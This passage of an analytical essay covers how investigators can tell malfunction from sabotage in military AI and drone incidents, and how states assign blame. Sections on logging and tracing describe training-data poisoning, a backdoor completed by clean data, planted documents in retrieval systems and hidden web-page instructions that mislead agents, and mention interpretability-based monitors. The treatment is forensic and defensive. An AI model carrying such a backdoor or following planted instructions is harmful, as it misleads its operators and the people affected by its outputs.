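Britain relies more on a single inquiry. A service inquiry, which replaced the kind of board that investigated the Tornado shootdown, establishes the facts and recommends ways to prevent another accident, without assigning blame. The Ministry of Defence publishes many of the reports with redactions, so outsiders can check the safety analysis, which they can't do with a recent American safety report. However, witnesses may be less frank if they expect their evidence to be published.

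The difference matters when allies are involved. The American instruction calls for a single combined safety board after an accident involving a foreign country. If any partner would not similarly protect the American part of the report, American investigators are not allowed to promise any confidentiality.

### When cyber specialists join

An independent investigator must establish where and how a serious fire on a military base started. Instruction 6055.07 has no equivalent requirement for a suspected hack. It requires fire, safety and legal investigations, but not cyber ones. An Air Force safety board can request technical experts, presumably including cyber specialists, but someone has to suspect an intrusion first. The Navy sent its first cyber team to the *McCain* amid public speculation about hackers, and such speculation is a poor basis for choosing which accidents to examine.

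If a fatal accident may have involved a crime, the inquiry by the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations takes precedence over the safety board's until the office has ruled out a crime. The office also handles counterintelligence, so it can look for a careless airman, a criminal or a foreign agent.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (2012) put suspicious cyber events in a category called "investigating" until analysts could decide what had happened. Analysts then reclassified malfunctions and false alarms as "explained anomalies". They could not close a case while it was still marked "investigating", which put pressure on them to choose an answer even when the evidence didn't support one.

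The suspected cause can also determine whether a safety investigation is required. Instruction 6055.07 exempts damage from sabotage, and damage from direct enemy action unless friendly fire is suspected. The Air Force tells commanders to open an inquiry to determine whether an exemption applies. But if enemy jamming and a software bug together brought down a drone, officials who blame enemy action may close the safety inquiry before anyone finds the bug.

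Many drone losses are never investigated as mishaps. The Department of the Air Force does not count a lost drone as a reportable mishap if a commander knowingly accepted the risk of losing it for operational reasons. The safety office sends a short email with the date, the drone's identity, the name of whoever accepted the risk and, if known, the place. This saves a lot of work in a war that destroys thousands of drones, but it can leave losses in heavily jammed areas uninvestigated. Those losses would show how often jamming and malfunctions each bring down a drone, which investigators need to know to judge later cases.

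The Pentagon's Instruction 6055.07 makes US Joint Forces Command responsible for a shared database of the causes of friendly-fire incidents. The Pentagon closed that command in August 2011, two months after issuing the instruction, but the version amended in 2019 still names it.

### What an AI system should record

A conventional flight recorder stores speed, altitude and control movements. It can show that the drone turned, but not what image the model received at the time or how it classified that image. To reconstruct this, investigators need the image exactly as the model received it, the scores for every possible answer, the threshold in use and the model version. They also need to know what appeared on the operator's screen.

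Saving all this takes little storage. A model that receives ten colour images a second, each 640 by 640 pixels, takes in about 12 megabytes a second. Ten minutes of that is 7.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Recovering the card is harder, especially from a drone designed to explode. Transmitting the images live would take a link of about 100 megabits a second, which few drones can maintain under jamming. A reasonable compromise is to transmit the scores and a hash of each image, and keep the images on board.

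Investigators also have to know that nobody edited the log. One method links the records together. If *r*ₜ is the record at time *t* and *H* is the hash function, the system calculates

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ)

In a hash-linked log, each hash depends on every record before it. If the drone sends its latest hash to base once a second, an intruder who later changes an old record will produce a chain that no longer matches the hashes held there. Linking protects records only after the system has written them. At Natanz, Stuxnet supplied readings that were false before they could be logged, so a linked log would have preserved them unchanged.

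Investigators need more extensive records for AI agents because a failure may begin many steps before anyone notices it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes of an incident into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as hidden instructions in a web page, and cognitive factors such as the agent misunderstanding a request. To help investigators tell these apart, they want developers and operators to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to provide them on request. They point out that existing incident reports rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

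This framework is good for finding where a failure began, but its categories do not separate malfunction from interference. A system factor can be a labelling error or deliberate poisoning. A false document in the agent's search results may come from an enemy or from a careless colleague. The proposal also assumes that developers will hand over sensitive logs, which is far from certain when the agent works for an intelligence agency.

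Investigators need the *provenance* of each document, image and model, which is a record of where it came from and who changed it. For the report on the Chinese ship, the record would list the documents the chatbot retrieved and their sources. For a targeting model, it would list the supplier of every batch of images, the people who labelled them and every later round of training. Retraining the model from these records is a weak check for tampering, because training runs on different hardware can produce slightly different models even when nobody has tampered with them.

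### Tracing poisoned examples

Even with good records, investigators may have millions of training examples to search. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), which started much of the research on tracing poisoned data, describes a tool for narrowing them down. The tool starts with a mistake the model made. It groups the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters, then estimates how the model would behave without one of the groups. If the model would still make the mistake, that group is probably not the cause, and the tool discards it. It repeats this until only suspicious examples remain.

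They tested the tool on six kinds of poisoning, in models that classified images or detected malware. At least 98.4 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. At those rates, in a training set with 500 poisoned examples, it would find about 484 and wrongly flag about eight clean ones. It also withstood four attempts to defeat it.

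Investigators would have less to work with than the researchers did. They might not know whether anyone had poisoned the data, and if an enemy had altered the scene instead, there would be no poisoned data to find. The tool also needs the training data. A military that adapts a public model may never have had the original data, so it could trace only the examples it added.

Finding the harmful training examples doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. A tired contractor who labels 500 friendly trucks as enemy launchers can damage a model just as a saboteur would. Investigators would have to check whether the errors came from one account, whether they all helped the enemy in the same way, and whether the contractor made similar mistakes elsewhere.

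*Homeopathic Learning*, the 2026 study in which clean data completed a backdoor, suggests that a tool for tracing bad behaviour to the data it depends on could identify clean examples as well as poisoned ones. An honest supplier's data would then meet the "but for" test, because the behaviour would not have occurred without it.

False information is easier to trace when it is in documents that a model looks up than when it is in the model's training data. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) retrieve the documents relevant to a wrong answer and have a language model judge which of them were planted to produce it. They repeat this, without retraining any model, until they have found the documents most likely to be responsible. Investigators of the Chinese ship report could have tried something similar if someone had saved the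 documents, but the method would not have identified who wrote a false one.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Investigators would also like to know why the model reached its answer, which interpretability research tries to explain from the model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team is shifting towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

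A tool like this could be very useful for generating leads after an accident. Suppose a model recommended a strike on a building, and the translated activity mentions a school. Investigators could then ask whether the model registered the school but recommended the strike without taking it into account. They should test this by replaying the case with and without the evidence of a school, because the translation may be wrong or may describe something that had no effect on the recommendation. They don't need a special recorder, because replaying the original model on the original inputs reproduces its internal activity.

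Investigators can't expect the same help with every system. Anthropic's work concerns large language models, while a drone may carry a small image classifier with no concepts that are easy to put into words.

### Missing and restricted evidence

All of these methods require the original model, and an ordinary repair can destroy it. After a fratricide, a commander will want to install a fix on every drone that evening. If the update overwrites the old version everywhere, investigators lose their best chance of reproducing the failure. The commander can still repair the other drones without delay, but should keep a few untouched and copy their memory first. A model that runs on a company's servers is harder to preserve, because the company may change or retire it without the military noticing.

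A contractor may own the model and refuse to let outsiders inspect it. The Department of the Air Force lets contractors advise a safety board as technical experts but not sit on it as primary members. This keeps a company from judging its own product, but the board may still depend on the company's engineers to explain how the model works. In serious accidents involving a weapon or information system, the Pentagon also requires the office that manages the system to analyze the hazards. That office knows the system well but has a stake in the findings. Contracts should therefore let government investigators run the model themselves, on inputs the company hasn't seen.

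The hardware investigators need may be at the bottom of the sea or in enemy hands. The Air Force tells its investigators to keep a recorder recovered from water in the purest water available and not to rinse or dry it. No procedure helps with a captured drone. If the enemy later publishes the drone's data, investigators have to consider that the enemy may have changed it. They could check if the drone had sent hashes of the data home during the flight.

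Secrecy restricts outside scrutiny even when the evidence survives. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, points out that classification can keep independent experts from the data they need, and that the state secrets privilege can keep evidence out of court. Sullivan contrasts this with civilian life, where a judge notices if a chatbot invents a legal citation. Secrecy can also hamper official investigators, for example if a unit that recorded an enemy jammer won't reveal how well it can locate jammers.

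Once a commander approves an Air Force accident report, the board's members must destroy their notes, emails and drafts. The physical evidence and original recordings survive. Losing the notes would matter if someone discovered a new kind of backdoor five years later and investigators wanted to review why the board had rejected sabotage.

### Who prefers which answer

Nearly everyone involved in an inquiry benefits from a particular finding. The crew would prefer machine failure, and the contractor misuse by the crew. For the command, an enemy attack may be less embarrassing than either. An enemy that did interfere benefits from a finding of malfunction. Sullivan writes that military institutions have strong incentives to classify a decision as correct. Sullivan also cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification,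 with confirmation bias a recurring problem.

The Air Force forbids anyone to push an accident board towards a particular conclusion, though the commander who appointed the board may suggest "alternative hypotheses". This exception is reasonable because a board that never considers interference will not find it. But the board's president, an officer with a career to consider, may take a suggestion as an order.

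Perrow warned that inquiries settle too quickly on operator error. One of his examples is a telephone failure in September 1991 that cut New York's air traffic controllers off from pilots. AT&T had tried to switch a telephone station to its own generators. The changeover failed, and the station ran on batteries for almost six hours before anyone noticed. The company blamed its technicians for not checking the alarms. The next day it admitted that some alarms had not been working. The workers' union then revealed that the three employees responsible had been away at a class on a new alarm system, and that managers had ordered some of the alarms disabled. Perrow concluded that it takes at least one independent party to get past the charge of operator error.

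Armed forces have no union to play this part, but outsiders have sometimes done so. The British board on the Tornado questioned how an American weapon classified its targets. After the *McCain*'s collision, the NTSB, a civilian agency, looked beyond the crew to the Navy's oversight. But outsiders are less likely to have clearance for a secret AI system, so governments would need to give some independent investigators access in advance.

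The best reply to Perrow is that investigators have to name a cause more specific than "complexity" before engineers can fix it. The Uber case supports this reply but also shows its danger. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked away from the road 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and it was right that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

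But Macrae also notes that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash, and had no system for checking that the remaining one was paying attention. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and that software was not designed to brake hard when a crash became unavoidable. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors, and replacing the operator would not have fixed any of these problems.

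Investigators should name causes but keep looking after they find the first one. A finding of "enemy jamming" can end an inquiry as early as "operator error" does, and it is even more convenient because nobody on the home side is at fault. If the inquiry stops there, the other drones will keep whatever flaw turned a false signal into an attack on friendly troops.

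## Blaming a state, and deciding in a crisis

After finding foreign interference, a government still has to work out whom to blame. If investigators conclude that a false satellite signal sent a drone into a friendly position, someone must then establish where the signal came from, who ran the transmitter, and whether any government wanted them to send it. *Attribution* covers the whole process, from identifying the technical cause to identifying the responsible state.

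### From interference to an order

Every step on the path can be likely while the conclusion remains doubtful, because the probabilities multiply. The figures here are invented.

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it are true | Probability that all the claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Someone interfered with the drone | 90% | 90% |
| The signal came from state A's territory | 85% | 77% |
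| A's armed forces ran the transmitter | 90% | 69% |
| A's leaders ordered or approved it | 70% | 48% |
| They wanted the drone to hit friendly troops | 40% | 19% |

An official who hears "90 per cent sure it was interference" and treats the incident as a planned attack by A's leaders would be wrong about four times in five. If the threshold for an accusation is 75 per cent, as in the earlier example, the government could say only that the signal came from A's territory. Further study of the wreckage would do little to raise the probabilities in the last two rows, which depend on what people in A's government intended. An intercepted order could raise all five.

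Establishing legal responsibility takes fewer steps. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules of state responsibility in 2001, and courts treat most of them as binding customary law. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so the third row is enough to make A responsible for the jamming. If a private group ran the transmitter, A is generally responsible only if it instructed, directed or controlled the group, or later adopted the act as its own. Leaders' intentions still matter when a government chooses its response, because a deliberate attack calls for a different response than the actions of a rogue crew.

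### What the International Court of Justice has required

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 45 sailors died. Nobody could show who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on the case in 1949 (*Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*). Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The court found this unproved, because "a charge of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty. Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them, and on that ground the court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

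The court reasoned that a victim can rarely collect direct evidence inside another state's borders, so it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Such evidence carries special weight when a series of linked facts leads to a single conclusion. The court found two such series. The first concerned Albania's conduct. Albania had kept a close watch on these waters, and an Albanian battery had fired towards British cruisers that May. Yet after learning of the minefield, Albania protested only about the British fleet, warned no ships and opened no investigation. The second concerned what people on shore could see. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast. Naval experts visited the site and concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed the minelaying.

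A state can therefore be liable for a hostile act that nobody has proved it committed. If a government knew that someone was spoofing satellite signals from its coast and warned no one, a victim could make a similar case. The argument is weaker for poisoned data or a hacked server, which a host government may be unable to detect. The court also said that a state's control of its territory does not by itself make it responsible or shift the burden of proof.

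Britain had swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The court ruled unanimously that this violated Albanian sovereignty, but it still relied on the mines as evidence. A court might treat a military that crosses a border to recover its crashed drone the same way.

The court was much stricter when a state had already used force. In October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and called it self-defence. The International Court of Justice (2003) ruled that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile.

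| American evidence | The court's objection |
|---|---|
| Satellite images of missile sites in territory Iran held | They were not clear enough |
| A Kuwaiti officer who saw a missile pass overhead | He testified ten years later and saw neither the launch nor the impact |
| Fragments of similar missiles | None came from this missile |
| A threat by Iran's president three months earlier | It could not show who carried out a particular attack |
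| Shipping organisations and publications that blamed Iran | Their original sources were unknown, and many reports can come from one source |

Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the war. The court did not have to decide which of the two had fired it, because the burden of proof was on the United States, and its claim of self-defence would fail if the evidence fell short.

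The evidence was better in the second incident. In April 1988 the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine, and searchers found others nearby with serial numbers that matched known Iranian mines. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both sides in the war were laying mines. That seems a very demanding standard, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court never said what its standard was. The United States had retaliated within four days of each incident. A government in that position can't wait for proof that would satisfy a court, but it should expect a court to ask later for physical evidence, such as missile fragments.

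### When a state pleads malfunction

A government whose drone hits a neighbouring country may admit that the drone was its own but say that it malfunctioned. A malfunction does not necessarily excuse the state under the 2001 rules. They contain no general requirement of intent, so whether an accident breaks the law depends on the particular obligation. A state may plead *force majeure*, which means that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. The commission gives the example of weather that pushes a state's aircraft into another country's airspace. The plea fails if the state's conduct helped to cause the situation, or if the state had accepted the risk.

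A known software bug would probably defeat the plea. Enemy jamming might support it, unless the state sent its drones into airspace where it knew they would be jammed. Normal accidents are an awkward case because a state that fields a complex, tightly coupled weapon can expect an accident eventually, even if it can't foresee which one. A court could reasonably say the state had accepted the risk.

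In February 2023, when one of its balloons drifted across the United States, China cited "force majeure" and said the balloon was a civilian research craft that winds had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon, but General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, later said that winds had probably carried it there. China's explanation of the route could therefore be true even if the balloon was built to spy.

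India's explanation of an accident in March 2022 was closer to the truth but incomplete. An unarmed Indian cruise missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked why India had not warned it immediately, and proposed a joint inquiry. India investigated alone, and in August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

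The law is less settled on whether the victim of a malfunction may strike back. A state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack". In the oil platforms case, the court remarked that nobody had shown that Iran's alleged minelaying was aimed specifically at the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether this remark makes hostile intent a general requirement. If it does, a state hit by a genuine malfunction can demand compensation but cannot strike back, which gives a state that attacked deliberately a strong reason to claim a malfunction.

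### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones, and at least 19 crossed into Poland. Polish and Dutch jets shot some of them down. Several of the drones Poland recovered were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia mixes with armed drones to exhaust Ukrainian air defences. Officials disagreed about why the drones had entered Poland.

| Explanation | Who favoured it | Main difficulty |
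|---|---|---|
| Deliberate probing of NATO's defences | Poland's prime minister Donald Tusk, Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky and Germany's defence minister Boris Pistorius | It requires knowledge of Russian intentions |
| A mistake | US president Donald Trump, who said it could have been one | So many drones crossed in one night |
| Electronic warfare | Belarus's military, which said the drones had lost their way | It has to explain why so many went the same way |

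Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland and offered to consult the Polish ministry. That statement is compatible with all three explanations, including a probe, which Russia could have carried out without planning to strike anything.

The number of drones that entered Poland rules out 19 separate accidents, but not a shared cause, such as one error in a route file that a whole batch of drones used or one spoofing transmitter that misled them all. If each of 400 drones had independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of straying into Poland, about two would have done so, and the chance of 19 or more would be far below one in a billion.

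The other public clues are also ambiguous. Tusk pointed out that many of the drones had come directly from Belarus, which makes a wrong turn over western Ukraine less likely. But Russian drones also fly through Belarus on their way to Ukraine. Unarmed decoys would suit a government that wanted to test NATO without killing anyone, but Russia was launching them in large numbers anyway. A deliberate probe seems the most likely explanation, though it is by no means proved. The routes stored in the drones would be better evidence than any of this. Waypoints inside Poland would be strong evidence against jamming, while a deliberate crossing would be much less likely if the waypoints were only in Ukraine.

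The most visible damage may have come from a different malfunction. A house in the village of Wyryki lost much of its roof, and a drone at first appeared to be the cause. The newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* then reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house after the missile's guidance failed, and a Polish minister later said that everything pointed to a Polish missile.

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia intended it. The alliance held consultations and sent more air defences to its eastern members. These measures made sense under every explanation, so governments did not have to establish intent first.

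### Stray drones in 2026

Ukraine's attacks on Russian ports and refineries have since led to many more incursions, mostly by drones from Ukraine, a friendly country. By December, 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Defence minister Martin Herem said the causes could be human or technical errors in setting routes, or Russian air defences, including electronic interference. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November.

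Ukraine has told Estonia that it did not deliberately route drones through Estonian airspace, and Herem believes it for reasons beyond friendship. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia, so fewer than 2 per cent strayed if "thousands" means at least 2,000. Most of the stray drones stayed only a few minutes, and their surviving parts contained nothing to contradict Ukraine's account. The count of stray drones may be incomplete, because Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

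Herem counts the drone that hit the Auvere power plant among the Ukrainian drones that came down in Estonia, although prosecutors had closed that case without establishing whose drone it was. A minister can reasonably rely on a pattern of similar incidents, but a prosecutor needs evidence about the particular drone.

Other governments had even less evidence. Latvia considered Russian electronic warfare as a possible cause when NATO jets shot down a drone over its territory in August (Enikos, *Συναγερμός στη Βαλτική*, 2026). In November, jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Sytas and Golubkova reported that one of that night's alerts covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Later that month, a drone briefly entered Latvia, and the interceptor Latvia launched returned without identifying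 the drone's origin (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

As more drones stray across the border, a deliberate crossing would be harder to recognize. After 39 accidental crossings, a Russian drone sent over the same border on purpose would look like another accident.

### A model of deterrence under doubt

Governments hope to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, but a threat is less effective if the attacker may never be identified. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses this problem as a game between one defender and several potential attackers.

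1. Chance gives at most one attacker an opportunity. That attacker, *i*, knows how much it would gain, *xᵢ*, and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender receives a signal. It may indicate business as usual, or it may point with more or less confidence to one of the attackers.
3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The signal can be wrong in several ways. In a false alarm, the defender sees signs of an attack although nobody attacked, for example because a malfunction looks like sabotage. In a missed attack, somebody attacked but the signal is "business as usual". The signal can also point to the wrong attacker.

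Retaliation costs its target 1. The defender gains *yᵢ* by retaliating against a guilty attacker and *yᵢ* − 1, which is a loss, by retaliating against an innocent one. If the defender thinks *i* is guilty with probability *β*, retaliation pays on average when

*β* > 1 − *yᵢ*

A defender with *yᵢ* = 0.25 therefore needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. The attacker, for its part, attacks when

*xᵢ* > Σₛ (*πᵢˢ* − *π₀ˢ*) *rᵢˢ*

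Here *πᵢˢ* is the probability of signal *s* if *i* attacks, *π₀ˢ* is its probability if nobody does, and *rᵢˢ* is the probability that the defender responds to that signal by retaliating against *i*. The sum is the extra risk of retaliation that *i* takes on by attacking. False alarms reduce this extra risk, because they expose *i* to retaliation even when nobody attacks.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. Better detection can backfire in this way. In a hypothetical example from the paper, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

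| | Before | After Iran improves its detection |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | One third | None |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | One third |
| How often Israel attacks, given the chance | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia attacks, given the chance | 50% | 100% |
| Iran's response to a detected attack | It retaliates | It never retaliates |

At first, only Saudi attacks look Saudi, so Iran can retaliate against them with confidence. After the improvement, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, an attack that looks Saudi is only 38 per cent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is really Israeli from 76 to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating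 for those as well, so Israel has no reason to hold back.

More precise evidence can also do harm. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding that code in an attack proves North Korean guilt, but attacks without it now look more like false alarms. The United States therefore becomes less willing to retaliate for them. In the paper's example, North Korea attacks 33 per cent of the time after the discovery, up from 25 per cent.

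Other improvements always help in the model, including reducing false alarms. In a version where detecting an attack and identifying the attacker are independent, *β* depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, so halving false alarms raises the defender's confidence as much as doubling the detection rate. This means that engineers who fix ordinary malfunctions in military systems also help deter sabotage.

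The model leaves out the worst consequence of retaliating against an innocent state, which is that the state might hit back. It only subtracts a fixed amount from the defender's payoff and ends the game. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. When Baliga and colleagues let the defender commit in advance, it did best by promising more retaliation after some signals, but sometimes less after those that were especially hard to attribute. A failure that could easily be a malfunction seems to be one of these hard-to-attribute signals.

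### Mistakes in both directions

A government can retaliate against a rival for something the rival did not do. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that investigators at first blamed Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports called it Russian. Within a day, NATO and Poland said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile.

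Mistaking an attack for a malfunction leaves the attacker free to try again. When the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, early theories included an accident and an old mine. Seven weeks later, a trawler dredged up parts of a torpedo. Investigators from South Korea and four other countries concluded that a North Korean submarine had fired it, which North Korea denied. Without the torpedo parts, the case for an attack would have been much weaker.

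A third party may want two other states to fight. Iran accused Iraq of this in the *Sea Isle City* case but did not prove it. An attacker that wants another state blamed does best to imitate one that is already suspect. In the model, the most imitated states are aggressive ones whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. So when the evidence points to the usual suspect, investigators should ask how hard that evidence would have been to fake.

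Smaller wars create more of these opportunities. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the great powers avoided fighting each other over Cold War proxy conflicts partly because they could talk directly and had hours to decide. They expect AI to shorten that time and to fill crises with convincing fakes. They judge that AI will increase the risk, but do not estimate by how much.

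Finally, a state can admit that a weapon was its own and lie about why it fired. AI makes this lie more believable, because people know that models fail in strange ways and investigators don't expect to find a faulty line of code. But the lie is harder to repeat. If a country's drones malfunction across a border about once a year, the chance of three independent malfunctions in one month is about one in 11,000. A bad software update could cause all three, however, so the neighbour should ask what changed before concluding that the country is lying.

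### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system Oko indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to advise his superiors, because missiles from America would arrive in about half an hour. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm.

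Petrov later explained that he had not expected a real attack to begin with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. His first reason amounts to a likelihood ratio. If 1 per cent of real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms would look like this, the report would be 50 times as likely under a false alarm as under a real attack. Even an officer who had put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent before the report would lower it to about 0.2 per cent. Tension was high, three weeks after the shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, but no plausible prior could have made five missiles look like a sensible attack.

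*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, since his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and they could have waited for radar to confirm it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, know of no war that began by accident. They distinguish *accidental escalation*, in which a state does something it never meant to do, from *inadvertent escalation*, in which it acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed a rival's red line. Escalation is accidental if a drone malfunctions and bombs a neighbouring country, and inadvertent if a crew jamming drones to protect a port sends one into that country.

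An officer in Petrov's position might find it harder in future to disagree with the machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that automation bias could lead an officer to leave the judgement to the model. Engineers would have to use simulated data to train a model to detect nuclear attacks, because no real examples exist. Petrov relied mainly on reasoning about what an attacker would sensibly do, information the satellites did not have.

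The same article gives some reasons for optimism. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. It also argues that states are less likely to automate dangerously if they are confident of their *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This confidence also makes it easier to wait for better evidence when a warning is doubtful, because the government has less to lose by waiting than one that fears losing its weapons within the hour.

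### Hotlines and joint inquiries

Waiting is more useful if the two sides can talk. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline costs little, but it helps only if both sides use it. India and Pakistan had one between their armies in 2022, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the stray missile. When the Pentagon asked for a call after shooting down the Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined.

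Prompt notification is better evidence of an accident than an explanation two days later, which only has to fit what everybody already knows. If India had announced the accident while the missile was in the air, Pakistan could have compared the warning with its own radar track. An accurate prediction of where the unarmed missile would land would have been evidence that India was telling the truth.

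A joint inquiry can persuade people who would not trust a national one, but it usually does not persuade the accused. Investigators from five countries did not convince North Korea's friends that it had sunk the *Cheonan*. North Korea offered to send its own inspectors, and South Korea refused. The refusal is understandable, since a guilty state could use an inspection to learn how the investigators had caught it. Joint inquiries are more promising when both governments would prefer to find that the incident was an accident.

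### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. It required ships to keep clear of each other and to signal before certain manoeuvres, and it banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit weapons, and it stayed in force through the worst years of the late Cold War.

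*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, a forum where governments would share information about the machine-learning systems their militaries deploy. It could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. That is a useful precedent, but it does not cover non-nuclear incidents, such as a drone boat ramming a frigate.

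The usual objection to arms control for military AI is that compliance is hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutron emissions to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model is safe, and interpretability research does not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

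This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits what a model can do, but a much less serious one for a treaty about incidents. The 1972 agreement worked without inspections because each captain could see what the other ship did. Its successor could likewise set rules for behaviour, such as a minimum distance between an uncrewed vessel and a foreign warship, a signal that a vessel has no crew, and a standard way to report that one has stopped responding. Such rules would also make incidents easier to interpret. If both navies know that uncrewed boats are supposed to stay a kilometre away, they can rule out a normal patrol when one comes closer and conclude that it either malfunctioned or was ordered to approach.

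The agreement would do little about sabotage, because a navy can see a boat approaching but cannot see that training data has been poisoned. States may also refuse to reveal which of their vessels are uncrewed, since an enemy could attack those without killing anyone.

### What a rival's assurance is worth

All these remedies face the objection that a guilty government would lie. If so, its denial is very weak evidence of innocence. Suppose every innocent state would deny an attack, and so would 95 per cent of guilty ones. A denial then lowers a 50 per cent probability of guilt to about 49 per cent. The American officials who planned to board the Chinese ship in spring 2026 would have learned almost nothing if Beijing had told them the cargo was harmless.

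Actions can be more informative when they are harder for a guilty state to take. Suppose 60 per cent of innocent states would hand over a drone's logs and let outsiders test its software, compared with 10 per cent of guilty ones. An offer to do so would lower the probability of guilt from 50 to 14 per cent. A refusal would raise it to only 69 per cent, because many innocent states would also refuse, to protect military secrets. Grounding the same type of drone everywhere is another useful signal, because it would hamper a state in the middle of an attack.

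Disbelieving a true assurance can also be dangerous. In 1983, the United States said that Flight 007 had strayed by accident. The Soviet Union said it could not trust the United States and insisted the flight was a spy mission. Soviet divers had secretly recovered the flight recorders, so Moscow had the evidence to check the American account. The recorders contained nothing to support the spy story, and Moscow hid them for nine years.

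A guilty state could forge its logs before handing them over. To prevent this, states could regularly deposit hashes of their drones' logs with a neutral country. The hashes would not reveal the logs' contents. A state could still make its drones record false data, but it would have to plan this before the incident.

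## Designs that limit harm whatever the cause

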